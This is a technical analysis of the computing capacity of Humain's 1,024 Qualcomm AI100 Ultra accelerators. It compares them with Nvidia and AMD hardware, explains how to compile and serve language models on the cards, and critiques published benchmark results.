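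The chip also works best with a steady stream of similar requests. Operators set the batch size and the number of cores per copy of a model when they compile it, according to Qualcomm's *Tune Performance*. In Qualcomm's example, each copy of BERT-large uses two cores, so a Standard card with 14 cores can run seven copies at once. Each core can run only one model at a time, and the chip does not switch between models automatically. If demand shifts to another model, the server has to free some cores and assign them to it, and those cores may sit idle until then.

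Writing long answers with a large model is the hardest case for this design because memory bandwidth limits the speed, as Qualcomm (2024) acknowledged in a blog post for developers. The weights of the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM take up 34 GB at 8 bits, 59 times the on-chip memory of a whole Ultra card, so the card has to read nearly all of them from LPDDR on every pass. Larger batches help, but an Ultra card running at its 8-bit peak would need nearly 800 simultaneous requests before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights, even ignoring the key-value caches.

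## Calculating how much computing 1,024 accelerators provide

Humain most likely received 1,024 Ultra cards, so the main calculation takes Qualcomm's ratings for one Ultra and multiplies each by 1,024:

- Power: 1,024 × 150 W = 153,600 W, or 153.6 kW.
- Main memory: 1,024 × 128 GB = 131,072 GB, or about 131 terabytes (TB).
- Memory bandwidth: 1,024 × 548 GB/s = 561,152 GB/s, or about 561 TB/s.
- Peak speed at 8 bits: 1,024 × 870 TOPS = 890,880 TOPS, or about 0.89 million.
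- Peak speed at 16 bits: 1,024 × 288 TFLOPS = 294,912 TFLOPS, or about 295,000.

All five totals are upper limits. The power total assumes that every card runs at its TDP at once, and the two speed totals assume that no multiplier ever waits for data. The bandwidth total applies only when every card has its own work. A single request runs on one card or a few, so it gets far less than 561 TB/s.

Suppose Humain used all the cards to run the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM, stored at 8 bits per weight. The model fits on one card, which could read the weights about 16 times per second. With one user per card, 1,024 users would each get at most about 16 tokens per second, or about 16,500 in total. Larger batches would raise the total. But each card would need its own copy of the model, and the copies would take up 35 TB, more than a quarter of the cards' combined memory, even without any key-value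 caches.

### The totals under other readings

The February reports leave some doubt about whether the 1,024 units are cards, chips or servers, and about which card Humain received. The table repeats the calculation for each possibility. The power figures include only the cards.

| 1,024 units are | Cards | Power (kW) | Memory (TB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit peak (thousand TOPS) | 16-bit peak (thousand TFLOPS) |
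|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips on Ultra cards | 256 | 38.4 | 33 | 140 | 223 | 74 |
| Single-chip Pro cards | 1,024 | 76.8 | 33 | 140 | 410 | 205 |
| Ultra cards | 1,024 | 153.6 | 131 | 561 | 891 | 295 |
| Servers with 8 Ultra cards | 8,192 | 1,229 | 1,049 | 4,489 | 7,127 | 2,359 |
| Servers with 16 Ultra cards | 16,384 | 2,458 | 2,097 | 8,978 | 14,254 | 4,719 |

Between 256 and 16,384 Ultra cards, every total grows 64-fold. No later choice in this calculation matters as much as the unit.

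The two smallest readings both come to 1,024 chips, so they have the same memory and bandwidth. They differ in power and peak speed because the Pro runs its chip at a faster clock.

### The share of 200 megawatts

The cards' 153.6 kW is 0.077% of the 200-megawatt target. This percentage only gives a sense of scale, because the AI100 racks may not count toward the target. Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm on the agreement, described it as 200 megawatts of AI200 and AI250 racks.

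Humain has not published how much power the servers, network and cooling add for its Qualcomm racks, but a newer Nvidia system can be used for a rough estimate. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists a TDP of 1,400 watts for each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack and an "all-in" power of 2.12 kW, which presumably includes each GPU's share of the other equipment. The ratio is 2.12 ÷ 1.4 = 1.51, and applying it to the Ultra cards gives about 233 kW, or 0.12% of the target.

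This allowance is probably too small for AI100 servers. In a server with eight Ultra cards, the cards draw only 1,200 watts, so the ratio leaves about 620 watts for the server's ordinary processors, memory, fans and network connection, plus its share of the building's cooling. But a larger allowance would hardly change the result. If the whole installation drew three times as much power as its cards, it would need only 461 kilowatts, less than 0.25% of 200 megawatts.

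With the 1.51 ratio, Humain would need about 860 deliveries of this size to reach 200 megawatts. Even under the largest interpretation, 1,024 servers with 16 cards each, the delivery would come to less than 2% of the target.

### Compared with one Nvidia rack

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs. Nvidia lists it with 20 TB of GPU memory, up to 576 TB/s of bandwidth and a 16-bit peak of 360 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS). The 1,024 Ultra cards have 295 PFLOPS.

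SuperX's *NVIDIA GB300*, a hardware vendor's specification sheet, lists the 360 PFLOPS as a "sparse" rating, so it isn't comparable with Qualcomm's figure. Nvidia's GPUs can skip half of the multiplications if half of the weights are zeros arranged in a fixed pattern, and the sparse rating counts the skipped multiplications as done. Most language models' weights don't follow that pattern. SemiAnalysis puts each GPU at 2,500 TFLOPS without counting skipped multiplications, which makes 180 PFLOPS for the rack. Qualcomm's peak for the AI100 follows directly from the number of multipliers and the clock speed, so it doesn't need this correction.

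Nvidia does not list the rack's power next to these specifications. ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, which draws on a brochure from the server maker Supermicro, puts it at 132 to 140 kW in typical operation. The 72 GPUs alone have a combined TDP of 101 kW, and SemiAnalysis's all-in figure is 153 kW.

| | 1,024 Ultra cards | One GB300 rack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Power, accelerators only | 154 kW | 101 kW |
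| Power, with the same 1.51 allowance | 233 kW | 153 kW |
| Accelerator memory | 131 TB | 20 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 561 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| 16-bit peak, not sparse | 295 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |

The total bandwidth of Humain's first phase is within 3% of that of a single Nvidia GB300 rack. Compared like for like, the Qualcomm equipment needs about 50% more power than Nvidia's. The raw figures are nearly equal, at 154 kW for Qualcomm and 153 kW for Nvidia, because the first covers only the bare cards and the second covers a complete system.

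The Ultra cards have a higher peak than the Nvidia rack at 16 bits and a much higher one for 8-bit integers. Nvidia has nearly dropped support for 8-bit integers and rates the rack at 24,000 TOPS, about 1/37 of the Qualcomm total. In practice, a model on a GB300 would use 8-bit floating-point numbers, for which SemiAnalysis's rating adds up to 360 PFLOPS per rack. The Qualcomm cards' 8-bit integer peak is about 2.5 times that figure. For 4-bit numbers, the Nvidia rack reaches 1,080 PFLOPS, while Qualcomm lists no 4-bit speed for the Ultra.

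The 1,024 Qualcomm cards have 6.5 times as much memory as the Nvidia rack's 72 GPUs, but they use more of it to store copies of each model. At 8 bits, storing one copy of the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM on each card or GPU would take 35 TB across the cards and 2.4 TB across the GPUs. That would leave 96 TB on the cards for key-value caches, a little over 5 times the roughly 18 TB left on the GPUs. The Nvidia rack has another 17 TB attached to its CPUs, but the GPUs read it much more slowly than their own memory.

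One GB300 GPU reads 8 TB/s, so with this model it could write up to 235 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 16 for one Ultra card. The total ceilings are nearly the same, at about 16,900 tokens per second for the Nvidia rack's 72 GPUs and 16,500 for 1,024 Ultra cards. Users would notice the difference, because the Nvidia rack would serve a few people very quickly while the Qualcomm cards would serve many people more slowly, though still at about three times the speed at which most adults read.

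The gap is wider for very large models. A model that needs more than 128 GB has to be split across several Ultra cards, each of which exchanges data with its server at about 32 GB/s in each direction. The GPUs in a GB300 rack exchange data at 900 GB/s each, about 28 times as fast. Nvidia can therefore treat the rack as one large accelerator, while Qualcomm's 1,024 cards work better as separate small ones.

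### Converting the total to H100s

People often compare AI data centers by converting their capacity to equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. Nvidia rates the most common version, the SXM, at 1,979 TOPS with 8-bit whole numbers and 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits, both without sparsity, and at 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Dividing the totals for 1,024 Ultra cards by these ratings gives three quite different numbers of equivalent H100s.

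| Measure | 1,024 Ultra cards | One H100 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8-bit operations | 890,880 TOPS | 1,979 TOPS | 450 |
| 16-bit operations | 294,912 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 298 |
| Memory bandwidth | 561 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 168 |

The highest estimate is 2.7 times the lowest because the AI100 Ultra has more computing power relative to its memory bandwidth than the H100 does. An Ultra card can do about 1,590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an H100 can do about 590. The 16-bit estimate falls between the two because the Ultra's peak speed drops to a third from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, while the H100's drops only to half.

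For a chatbot that writes long answers, memory bandwidth is the best measure, and by that measure the 1,024 accelerators are equivalent to about 168 H100s. Reading long documents, classifying images and generating pictures depend more on arithmetic speed. For those tasks, the accelerators are equivalent to about 450 H100s if the model runs on 8-bit integers, or 298 if it needs 16-bit precision.

Chip companies now sell different hardware for processing a language model's prompt and for generating its answer. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a system that uses Nvidia's GB300 for the prompt and Cerebras's CS-3 for the answer, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). They have not yet published benchmarks for it. The AI100's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth makes it better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers.

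Many jobs mix the two. Captioning, the work Humain later described for Adobe, means reading an image and writing a short description. Suppose that the image and instructions take up 2,000 tokens and the caption 100, that the model has 34 billion 8-bit weights, and that each accelerator writes 32 captions at a time. Ignoring key-value caches, an Ultra card would need at least:

- 0.156 seconds per request to read the input (136 trillion operations at 870 TOPS)
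- 0.194 seconds per request to write the caption (100 passes of 0.062 seconds, shared among 32 requests)

This adds up to 0.35 seconds. An H100 would need 0.069 and 0.032 seconds, or about 0.10 in total, making it about three and a half times as fast as an Ultra card. For this job, the 1,024 cards are therefore equivalent to about 290 H100s. Longer captions would lower that number toward 168, and larger batches would raise it. Adobe's real model and batch size could be quite different, and neither accelerator would reach its peak performance.

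The 1,024 units could equal anywhere from 42 H100s, if they are single chips compared by bandwidth, to about 7,200, if they are 16-card servers compared by 8-bit operations. An H100 equivalent for this deployment therefore means little without saying which unit was counted and which measure was used.

### Beside Humain's AMD and Nvidia hardware

Humain also runs newer accelerators from Nvidia and AMD and expects to add far more. *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) reports that Humain's Nvidia cloud had 1.1 megawatts in operation at the start of September 2026 and was more than 90% in use. The Qualcomm cards would need about a fifth of that power, including the allowance for servers and cooling.

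EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes a planned next phase of 14 megawatts with about 6,000 B300 GPUs, the same type as in the existing cloud. At that rate, 1.1 megawatts would power about 470 GPUs. If each has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, like the closely related GPUs in the GB300, the cloud has nearly seven times the bandwidth of the Qualcomm cards.

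The AMD installation is larger still, but its size at any given date is less clear. On 31 August, AMD (2026) announced that its MI355X GPUs were serving Humain's customers, but did not say how many. Middle East AI News reported Amin as saying that Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the site the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States, so these GPUs do the same kind of work as the Qualcomm racks. Each MI355X has 288 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s and a maximum power draw of 1,400 watts. About 70 would match the combined memory bandwidth of all 1,024 Ultra cards.

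| Hardware at Humain | Status | Accelerators | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Multiple of the Qualcomm cards |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qualcomm AI100 Ultra | Delivered February 2026 | 1,024 | 561 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300, first cluster | Running by September 2026 | about 470 | 3,800 | 7 |
| Nvidia B300, next phase | Planned from late 2026 | about 6,000 | 48,000 | 86 |
| AMD MI355X | Partly or fully running; total planned for 2026 | 13,000 | 104,000 | 185 |

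The AMD row assumes that all 13,000 GPUs are MI355Xs. Even if only a tenth of them were running, that tenth would have more than 18 times the bandwidth of the Qualcomm cards.

If the 1,024 accelerators are servers, the Qualcomm delivery would look less marginal. With eight Ultra cards per server, it would have more memory bandwidth than Humain's first Nvidia cluster. With 16, it would have more than twice as much as that cluster. It would still fall far short of 13,000 AMD GPUs.

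The plans for 2027 overlap, so adding them up would count some capacity twice. After the 14-megawatt phase, Humain intends to install 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, or about 21,000 GPUs. Humain's own cloud would get 20 megawatts of this. An unnamed American customer would get the other 50, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) also reports. Humain had earlier targeted 35.1 megawatts for its cloud by 2027. The existing 1.1 megawatts, the 14 megawatts of B300s and the cloud's 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin add up to exactly that, so most of the "new" cloud capacity was probably already in the target. The Vera Rubin part still depended on final agreements in October.

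Humain's long-range plans are much larger. Fortune (2025) reported an AMD deal for 500 megawatts within five years, and AMD now speaks of up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. Nvidia announced up to 500 megawatts in May 2025, beginning with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300 GPUs. Those GPUs would fill 250 racks, and the Qualcomm cards together would have about as much memory bandwidth as one rack.

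## Getting a language model to run on the cards

Before preparing a language model for the AI100, an operator needs to know whether the model fits in the cards' memory and how fast it could generate text. Simple arithmetic is enough to rule out a model that is too large or too slow.

### Memory for the weights and the cache

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits per weight, 70 billion parameters take up 70 × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 GB, which is more than the 128 GB of memory on an Ultra card. The table gives the size of the weights in GB.

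| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion | 16 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| 70 billion | 140 | 70 | 52.5 | 35 |
| 100 billion | 200 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

Only the two largest models at 16 bits are too big for one card. The 4-bit column is theoretical, however. According to Qualcomm's *Quantization*, the software expands weights in AWQ, a popular 4-bit format, to 32 bits and then compresses them to MXFP6, a 6-bit format. A model downloaded in AWQ therefore takes up as much of the card's memory as a 6-bit one. MXFP6 uses 6.25 bits per weight because every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, so 70 billion parameters take up 54.7 GB and 100 billion take up 78.1 GB.

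The rest of the memory holds the key-value caches, which store one key and one value per token in each layer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each key and each value consists of 1,024 numbers. That makes 2 × 80 × 1,024 = 163,840 numbers per token, which take up 0.33 MB at 16 bits or about 0.17 MB in MXINT8, an 8-bit format that Qualcomm offers for the cache. In MXINT8, a text of 4,096 tokens needs about 0.7 GB. With its weights in MXFP6, the model leaves 73 GB free on an Ultra card, enough for about 100 such texts, ignoring the space needed for the program and its intermediate results.

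### The 32-billion and 100-billion claims

Ferreira wrote that the Ultra's 128 GB of memory "reportedly" limited it to models with up to 32 billion parameters, but named no source. Qualcomm had claimed at launch that one card could support models with 100 billion parameters and two cards 175 billion.

Qualcomm's claims are consistent with the cards' memory capacity. An uncompressed 32-billion-parameter model fills half of one card's memory. A 100-billion-parameter model fits on one card if its weights average no more than about 10 bits, and a 175-billion-parameter model fits on two cards at up to 11.7 bits per weight. The claims for the two larger models therefore assume quantized weights, although Qualcomm did not name a format.

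Users have also run models with more than 32 billion parameters. The researchers who tested the Ultra cards in San Diego ran a 70-billion-parameter model on a single card and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on four chips, the number on one card. Scout has 109 billion parameters, which take up about 85 GB in MXFP6. The "17B" in its full name counts only the parameters it uses for each token. Qualcomm's *Validated Models* includes Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters and would nearly fill the memory of two cards before any cache.

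The 32-billion figure probably comes from the same San Diego researchers, who recommended the card particularly for models under 32 billion parameters. The recommendation could easily have become a limit as people repeated it. Someone may also have confused the card with one of its chips, each of which has 32 GB of memory, exactly enough for 32 billion weights at 8 bits. The National Research Platform's *Cloud AI 100*, the guide for users of the San Diego cards, gives a limit of about 25 billion parameters per "device", where a device is one chip.

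Qualcomm claims only that a model fits on the card. If a 100-billion-parameter model uses all its weights for every token, a single Ultra card could generate at most seven tokens per second for one user, which is slightly faster than most adults read.

Ferreira's broader point that current models have outgrown the card is true of the largest ones. In August, the open-source project vLLM (2026), whose software runs language models for many users at once, announced support for Qwen3.8, a Chinese model with 2.4 trillion parameters. It needs two servers of Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X GPUs, or one server for a 4-bit version. In MXFP6, Qwen3.8's weights alone would fill nearly 15 Ultra cards.

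### How fast the model can write

The maximum number of passes per second is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. Multiplying that by the batch size gives the maximum number of tokens per second. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama in MXFP6, an Ultra card can make at most 548 GB/s ÷ 54.7 GB = 10 passes per second. With 8-bit weights, the maximum is 7.8.

Reading the caches lowers the ceiling as the batch grows. The next table assumes every request has a full cache of 4,096 tokens in MXINT8.

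| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second, counting weights only | Tokens per second, counting weights and caches | The same, per user |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 80 | 73 | 9.1 |
| 32 | 321 | 228 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1,002 | 442 | 4.4 |

At 100 requests, the simple ceiling is more than twice the better one. Arithmetic is still not the bottleneck, since it would take about 0.05 seconds per pass, while reading takes 0.23 seconds.

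Both ceilings also assume that all four chips read at the same time. If each chip held a quarter of the layers, the chips would have to take turns on a single request, and the ceiling would fall to the speed of one chip, 2.5 passes per second. The compiler can avoid this by giving each chip a slice of every matrix, but then the chips must combine their partial results about twice per layer, or 160 times per pass for this model. At 50 microseconds each, these exchanges would add 8 milliseconds to a 100-millisecond pass. Measured speeds are well below the ceilings.

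Some models and methods generate tokens faster than the simple formula predicts. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token through only some of its weights. With 17 billion active parameters, it reads about 13 GB per pass, so a single user can get at most 41 tokens per second, rather than the 6 that its full size would suggest. The advantage shrinks in large batches, because different requests need different weights and together may use most of the model's 85 GB.

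Another exception is speculative decoding, which Qualcomm demonstrated on the AI100 in 2024 with models of up to 7 billion parameters. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts two on average and adds one of its own, each pass yields three tokens instead of one. The gain depends on how often the small model's predictions are correct and how long they take.

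### Exporting the model to ONNX

Developers usually publish a language model as weights and code for PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The AI100 can't run this directly. A November 2026 copy of Qualcomm's *Support* page divides the work into exporting, compiling and running the model. Exporting produces a file in ONNX, an open format that stores the model's operations, their order and the weights. The compiler also accepts some other formats but supports the most operations in ONNX.

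Operators normally use Qualcomm's Efficient Transformers library to prepare language models. They give it a folder containing their own model or the name of one on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The library replaces parts of the model with versions Qualcomm has rewritten for the chip, then exports the result. Some of the changes keep numbers within the range of a 16-bit format.

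The library supports models by architecture, the code structure that related models share. Qualcomm promises that once the library supports an architecture, such as Mistral's, every model based directly on it will work without further changes. A company that has trained a Llama or Mistral model further on its own data should therefore have little trouble running it on the cards. The same would be true of Humain's ALLaM if it has one of the supported architectures.

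A new model architecture is the most likely obstacle, because Qualcomm's software may not support it yet. According to the release notes for Qualcomm's *Efficient Transformer Library*, version 1.20 added Llama 4 Scout and Grok-1, and version 1.21 added OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, and the image generator Flux. Anyone who wants to run a model with an unsupported architecture has to wait for a later version or rewrite the relevant parts by following Qualcomm's instructions. The problem should show up early, as an error during export or compilation. The compiler can also print a list of the operations it supports, which an engineer can check against the model's operations beforehand.

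### Choosing a number format

Leaving the weights at 16 bits is simplest and avoids further rounding, but it takes 2.6 times as much memory as MXFP6 and slows text generation accordingly. In MXFP6, each weight has one sign bit, two exponent bits and three fraction bits, and each group of 32 weights shares a scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.9, the scale is 0.125, and a weight of 0.3172 is about 2.54 times the scale. The format has steps of 0.25 in that range, so the compiler stores 2.5, which converts back to 0.3125, an error of 0.0047. The 32 weights take up 25 bytes instead of 64.

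Qualcomm describes the change to MXFP6 as a direct conversion after training, so the operator does not have to retrain the model. An AWQ model is rounded twice, first to 4 bits and then to MXFP6, and the second rounding can't restore the precision lost in the first. For models published in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, Qualcomm advised using MXFP6 for the weights and MXINT8 for the cache.

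MXFP6 lets the chip read weights faster but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because the chip converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. The relevant peak for an Ultra card is therefore 288 TFLOPS, not the advertised 870 TOPS. Processing a 2,000-token prompt with the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM would take at least 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds at the 8-bit peak. The estimate of H100 equivalents for captioning is too favorable to Qualcomm if Humain uses MXFP6.

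The compiler can also use 8-bit whole numbers for the arithmetic itself. In that case, the operator first runs sample inputs through the model to record the range of values in each part, and the compiler uses these ranges to choose step sizes. This takes more work, and unusual inputs can fall outside the recorded ranges.

Rounding errors are hard to notice because they produce no error message. The model still writes fluent text but may make more mistakes. To check for this, the operator has to ask the original and compressed models the same questions and compare their answers, preferably on the kind of work the customer will send. For ALLaM, that means testing in Arabic.

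Overflow is easier to spot because it makes the model write nonsense. The largest number in the usual 16-bit format is 65,504, and some models produce larger values because their developers trained them in a format with a wider range. The results then become infinite or undefined. The compiler can warn about such precision problems, according to Qualcomm's *qaic-compile*, and the operator can keep the affected operations at 32 bits.

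### Fixing the batch and context length

The compiler plans memory use in advance, so the operator has to fix both the batch size and the context length, which is the maximum number of tokens in the prompt and answer combined. On an Nvidia GPU, vLLM can divide the cache into small blocks and allocate them as a text grows, a method called PagedAttention. Qualcomm's version did not support this as of October 2025. Qualcomm's *vLLM* guide for release 1.19 tells users to make each block as long as the whole context and to set the number of blocks to the batch size.

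Each place in the batch has enough memory reserved for the longest permitted text. With a context of 4,096 tokens, one Ultra card running the 70-billion-parameter Llama has room for about 100 places. With 32,768 tokens, each place needs 5.5 GB, and only 13 fit. A 2,000-token conversation would then use 6% of the memory reserved for it.

If the context is too short, the server has to reject or shorten long texts. If there are too few places, requests wait in a queue, so users wait a long time for the first word, and the rest then appears at normal speed. To fix either problem, the operator needs a program compiled with different numbers. Newer releases reduce the problem. Qualcomm's *vLLM* overview of the current software lists a feature that lets the chip switch between several context lengths while running, to speed up the processing of long contexts.

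The operator also sets how many prompt tokens the chip processes in one pass. Qualcomm's example, written for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, uses 128, which would be a poor choice for a model with 70 billion. For the larger model, each pass of 128 tokens needs 0.06 seconds of arithmetic at the 16-bit peak, but reading the weights takes 0.10 seconds. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs eight such passes, or at least 0.8 seconds. With 256 tokens per pass, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and the same prompt takes about 0.5 seconds.

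Image input can limit batch size further. Llama 4 Scout handles several requests at once only if the operator turns off its image processing, according to Qualcomm's *Multimodality Support with vLLM*. Other models that read images, including Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5, haven't had this restriction since version 1.21 of the export library.

### Splitting the model and compiling it

The operator lists the chips that should share the model, and the compiler divides the matrices among them. The default in the 1.19 guide is one chip. An operator who forgets to change it will run out of memory at 32 GB, even though the Ultra card has 128 GB.

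In the standard version of vLLM, engineers spread a model over several GPUs by setting a number called the tensor-parallel size. Qualcomm doesn't support this method and advises leaving the setting alone, so engineers who copy a command from an Nvidia server may need to change it.

More chips provide more bandwidth but also have to exchange more data. When the 70-billion-parameter model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chips exchange intermediate results 160 times, each time sending about 16 MB at 16 bits. Over a link of 16 GB per second, the exchanges take at least 0.16 seconds in total, on top of the half second of arithmetic. Qualcomm recommends sending the intermediate results in MXINT8, which halves the data and, according to the company, often has a negligible effect on accuracy. If adding chips hardly improves the speed, the exchanges are a likely cause.

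The compiler then turns the ONNX file into a Qaic Program Container (QPC), the only format the AI100 runs. Qualcomm's *Compile the Model* lists the main choices as the number of cores and how finely to divide the operations and weights among them. A poor choice normally gives correct answers but more slowly, so the operator has to compile several versions and measure their speed. The compiler can print performance warnings that help narrow the search.

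Compilation can also make startup slow. Qualcomm's *Run vLLM* warns that the first start "may take significant time" because the software has to download, export and compile the model. The software usually runs in a container, an isolated package that loses its temporary files when it stops, so every restart is as slow as the first unless the operator has set up permanent storage for the QPC. In a cluster, the management software may also time out before the server has started. Qualcomm's remedy for these time-outs is to build the model into the container beforehand.

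Humain could largely avoid the delay by compiling each model once and copying the QPC to all its servers. Since version 1.21 of the library, even a computer without Qualcomm's driver software can compile the model. vLLM can then load the QPC directly.

### Serving the model

To serve the model, the operator starts Qualcomm's version of vLLM with the model's name and the chosen settings. Applications can then send it requests in the same format they would use for OpenAI's models, so a customer often has to change little more than the address. As soon as one request in the batch finishes, vLLM replaces it with a new one.

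The server's CPU can become a bottleneck because, after each pass through the model, it may have to choose the next token from the probabilities the model has calculated. A server with eight Ultra cards could run eight copies of vLLM, and if each starts as many threads as it can, they compete for the same CPU. This leaves the AI100 chips idle and slows responses. Qualcomm recommends limiting the threads per copy, and its newer software can choose the tokens on the AI100 chips instead.

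If a card does not respond, the management tool may show its status as "Error". Qualcomm's support page attributes this to a card that has not finished starting, a user who lacks the necessary permissions, or an unsupported system. Resetting the chip sometimes helps.

Large installations can also process prompts and generate answers on separate chips. An example in Qualcomm's *Disaggregated Serving Support with vLLM* uses 16 chips for prompts and 8 for answers, with a separate QPC for each group. This keeps a long prompt from delaying answers already in progress. But the operator has to guess the right split in advance, and one group will have spare capacity if the mix of requests changes.

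### The same job on an Nvidia GPU

On Nvidia hardware, an operator can skip the separate export and compilation steps. A single vLLM command downloads GPT-OSS and starts the server. vLLM does some compiling at startup, but the operator can change the batch size or context length without preparing a new model file. Qualcomm now also offers a single command for supported models, so the first attempt can look much the same on both. Qualcomm's cards take more work when the model is new or the settings need to change.

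The software for Nvidia is also more up to date. Qwen3.8 ran on Nvidia and AMD GPUs from the day of its release because it reused an architecture that vLLM already supported. Qualcomm's library could also run a new model this way, but only if the library already had the model's architecture. Qualcomm has users modify vLLM 0.6.0 in its guide for release 1.19, while the first vLLM release for GPT-OSS was based on version 0.10.1. *LLM Inference with Qualcomm QAIC*, from Wallaroo, which sells software for running AI models, has a table of the vLLM settings that work on each chipmaker's hardware.

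*Here is Why the Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 is Not Everywhere* (Kennedy, 2026) provides independent evidence of the extra effort. Kennedy tested a laptop with two of the 32 GB accelerators against computers with Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips. The Qualcomm setup worked properly, with results within 1.4% of the reference figures. But Kennedy had to limit the comparison to models that already ran on Qualcomm's hardware or compiled fairly easily, and expected fewer quantization options on that hardware. The other computers needed no tuning for the test. Because the test used a laptop, it provides little evidence about running a data center, but the same limits on models and number formats apply to the Ultra.

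How much work this takes for Humain depends on how many different models it wants to run. A company that uses a few models for months can reuse the preparation across 1,024 cards. The work would be a much greater burden for a cloud service whose customers bring their own models and expect them to run the same day. Some of it would carry over to newer hardware, since Qualcomm's compiler already accepts the AI200 as a target, but each model needs a new QPC.

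## Checking speed and power use against measurements

Few people outside Qualcomm have published speed tests of the Ultra card with language models. The most detailed test is in *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters*, which researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published in July 2025. They replaced most of its results in October. The errors in the July version are so large that a buyer shouldn't rely on its numbers, which make the card look fast and efficient.

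### The San Diego results of July 2025

The researchers ran 15 open models on a server with eight Ultra cards and compared the cards with several Nvidia GPUs and AMD's MI300A. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to a 90-billion-parameter Llama that also accepts images. In each test they sent the same prompt 100 to 500 times, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 requests open at once, and took medians of the results. They took power readings from each manufacturer's monitoring tool, which covers the accelerators but not the rest of the server.

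For each model, the researchers compared Qualcomm's chips with the fastest GPU setup. The table shows seven of the 15 models. Tokens per joule is the speed divided by the power.

| Model | Fastest GPU setup | GPU tokens/s | GPU watts | AI100 chips | AI100 tokens/s | AI100 watts | GPU tokens per joule | AI100 tokens per joule |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 (117 million) | 1 A100 | 4,114 | 416 | 2 | 5,387 | 150 | 9.9 | 35.9 |
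| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 A100 | 4,338 | 260 | 2 | 5,531 | 148 | 16.7 | 37.3 |
| Granite-20B | 1 H200 | 3,680 | 360 | 2 | 2,760 | 441 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-32B | 8 A6000 | 3,294 | 1,242 | 4 | 4,930 | 294 | 2.7 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 1 H200 | 4,333 | 381 | 6 | 4,528 | 439 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 H200 | 5,366 | 317 | 6 | 5,793 | 441 | 16.9 | 13.1 |
| Llama 90B Vision | 1 H200 | 3,556 | 477 | 6 | 5,961 | 437 | 7.5 | 13.6 |

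By these figures, Qualcomm's chips were more efficient than the GPU for 12 of the 15 models, and their lead was largest on small models. The GPU was more efficient for the other three, Granite-20B and both 70-billion-parameter models. The AMD results appear only in a bar chart, and some of the models did not run on the MI300A.

Qualcomm gave the researchers access to hardware, technical guidance and help with debugging. That is common in tests of unusual hardware, but the researchers do not thank anyone at Nvidia or AMD, so the GPUs may have had less expert tuning. The strongest GPU was also at a disadvantage because it was part of a GH200, which pairs the GPU with an Arm processor, and the researchers noted that vLLM had compatibility problems on Arm.

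Using the fastest GPU setup as the baseline also distorts some of the comparisons. For DeepSeek-Qwen-32B, that setup was eight older A6000 cards drawing 1,242 watts. A single A100 ran the same model at 2,728 tokens per second, 83% as fast as the eight cards. Even if it drew 443 watts, the most that any single A100 drew in the study, it would have generated 6.2 tokens per joule. Qualcomm's advantage in tokens per joule would then fall from a factor of 6.3 to 2.7.

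### Errors in the July figures

The researchers' power figures exceed Qualcomm's rating of 150 watts for a four-chip card. They list Granite-20B at 441 watts on two chips, or half a card. The number of chips may be a misprint, since six chips are listed at about the same power in other rows. But even in those other rows, models using two, three, four or six chips are listed at 69 to 76 watts per chip, about twice a chip's share of the card's rating. In October the same researchers measured about 36 watts per chip.

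So either the July power figures are twice as high as they should be, or the researchers counted only half the chips they used. If the power figures are wrong, the cards were twice as efficient as the table shows. If the chip count is wrong, the efficiency figures are correct, but each result took twice as many chips as reported.

The speeds are a bigger problem. In a second table, the researchers list Llama 3.3 70B at 4,528 tokens per second on a single Ultra card. Under the memory-bandwidth ceiling, the smallest batch that could reach this speed is the speed times the size of the weights, divided by the bandwidth. With weights in MXFP6, that is 4,528 × 54.7 ÷ 548 = 452 requests. The researchers never had more than 256 requests open at once, and they do not state which number format they used.

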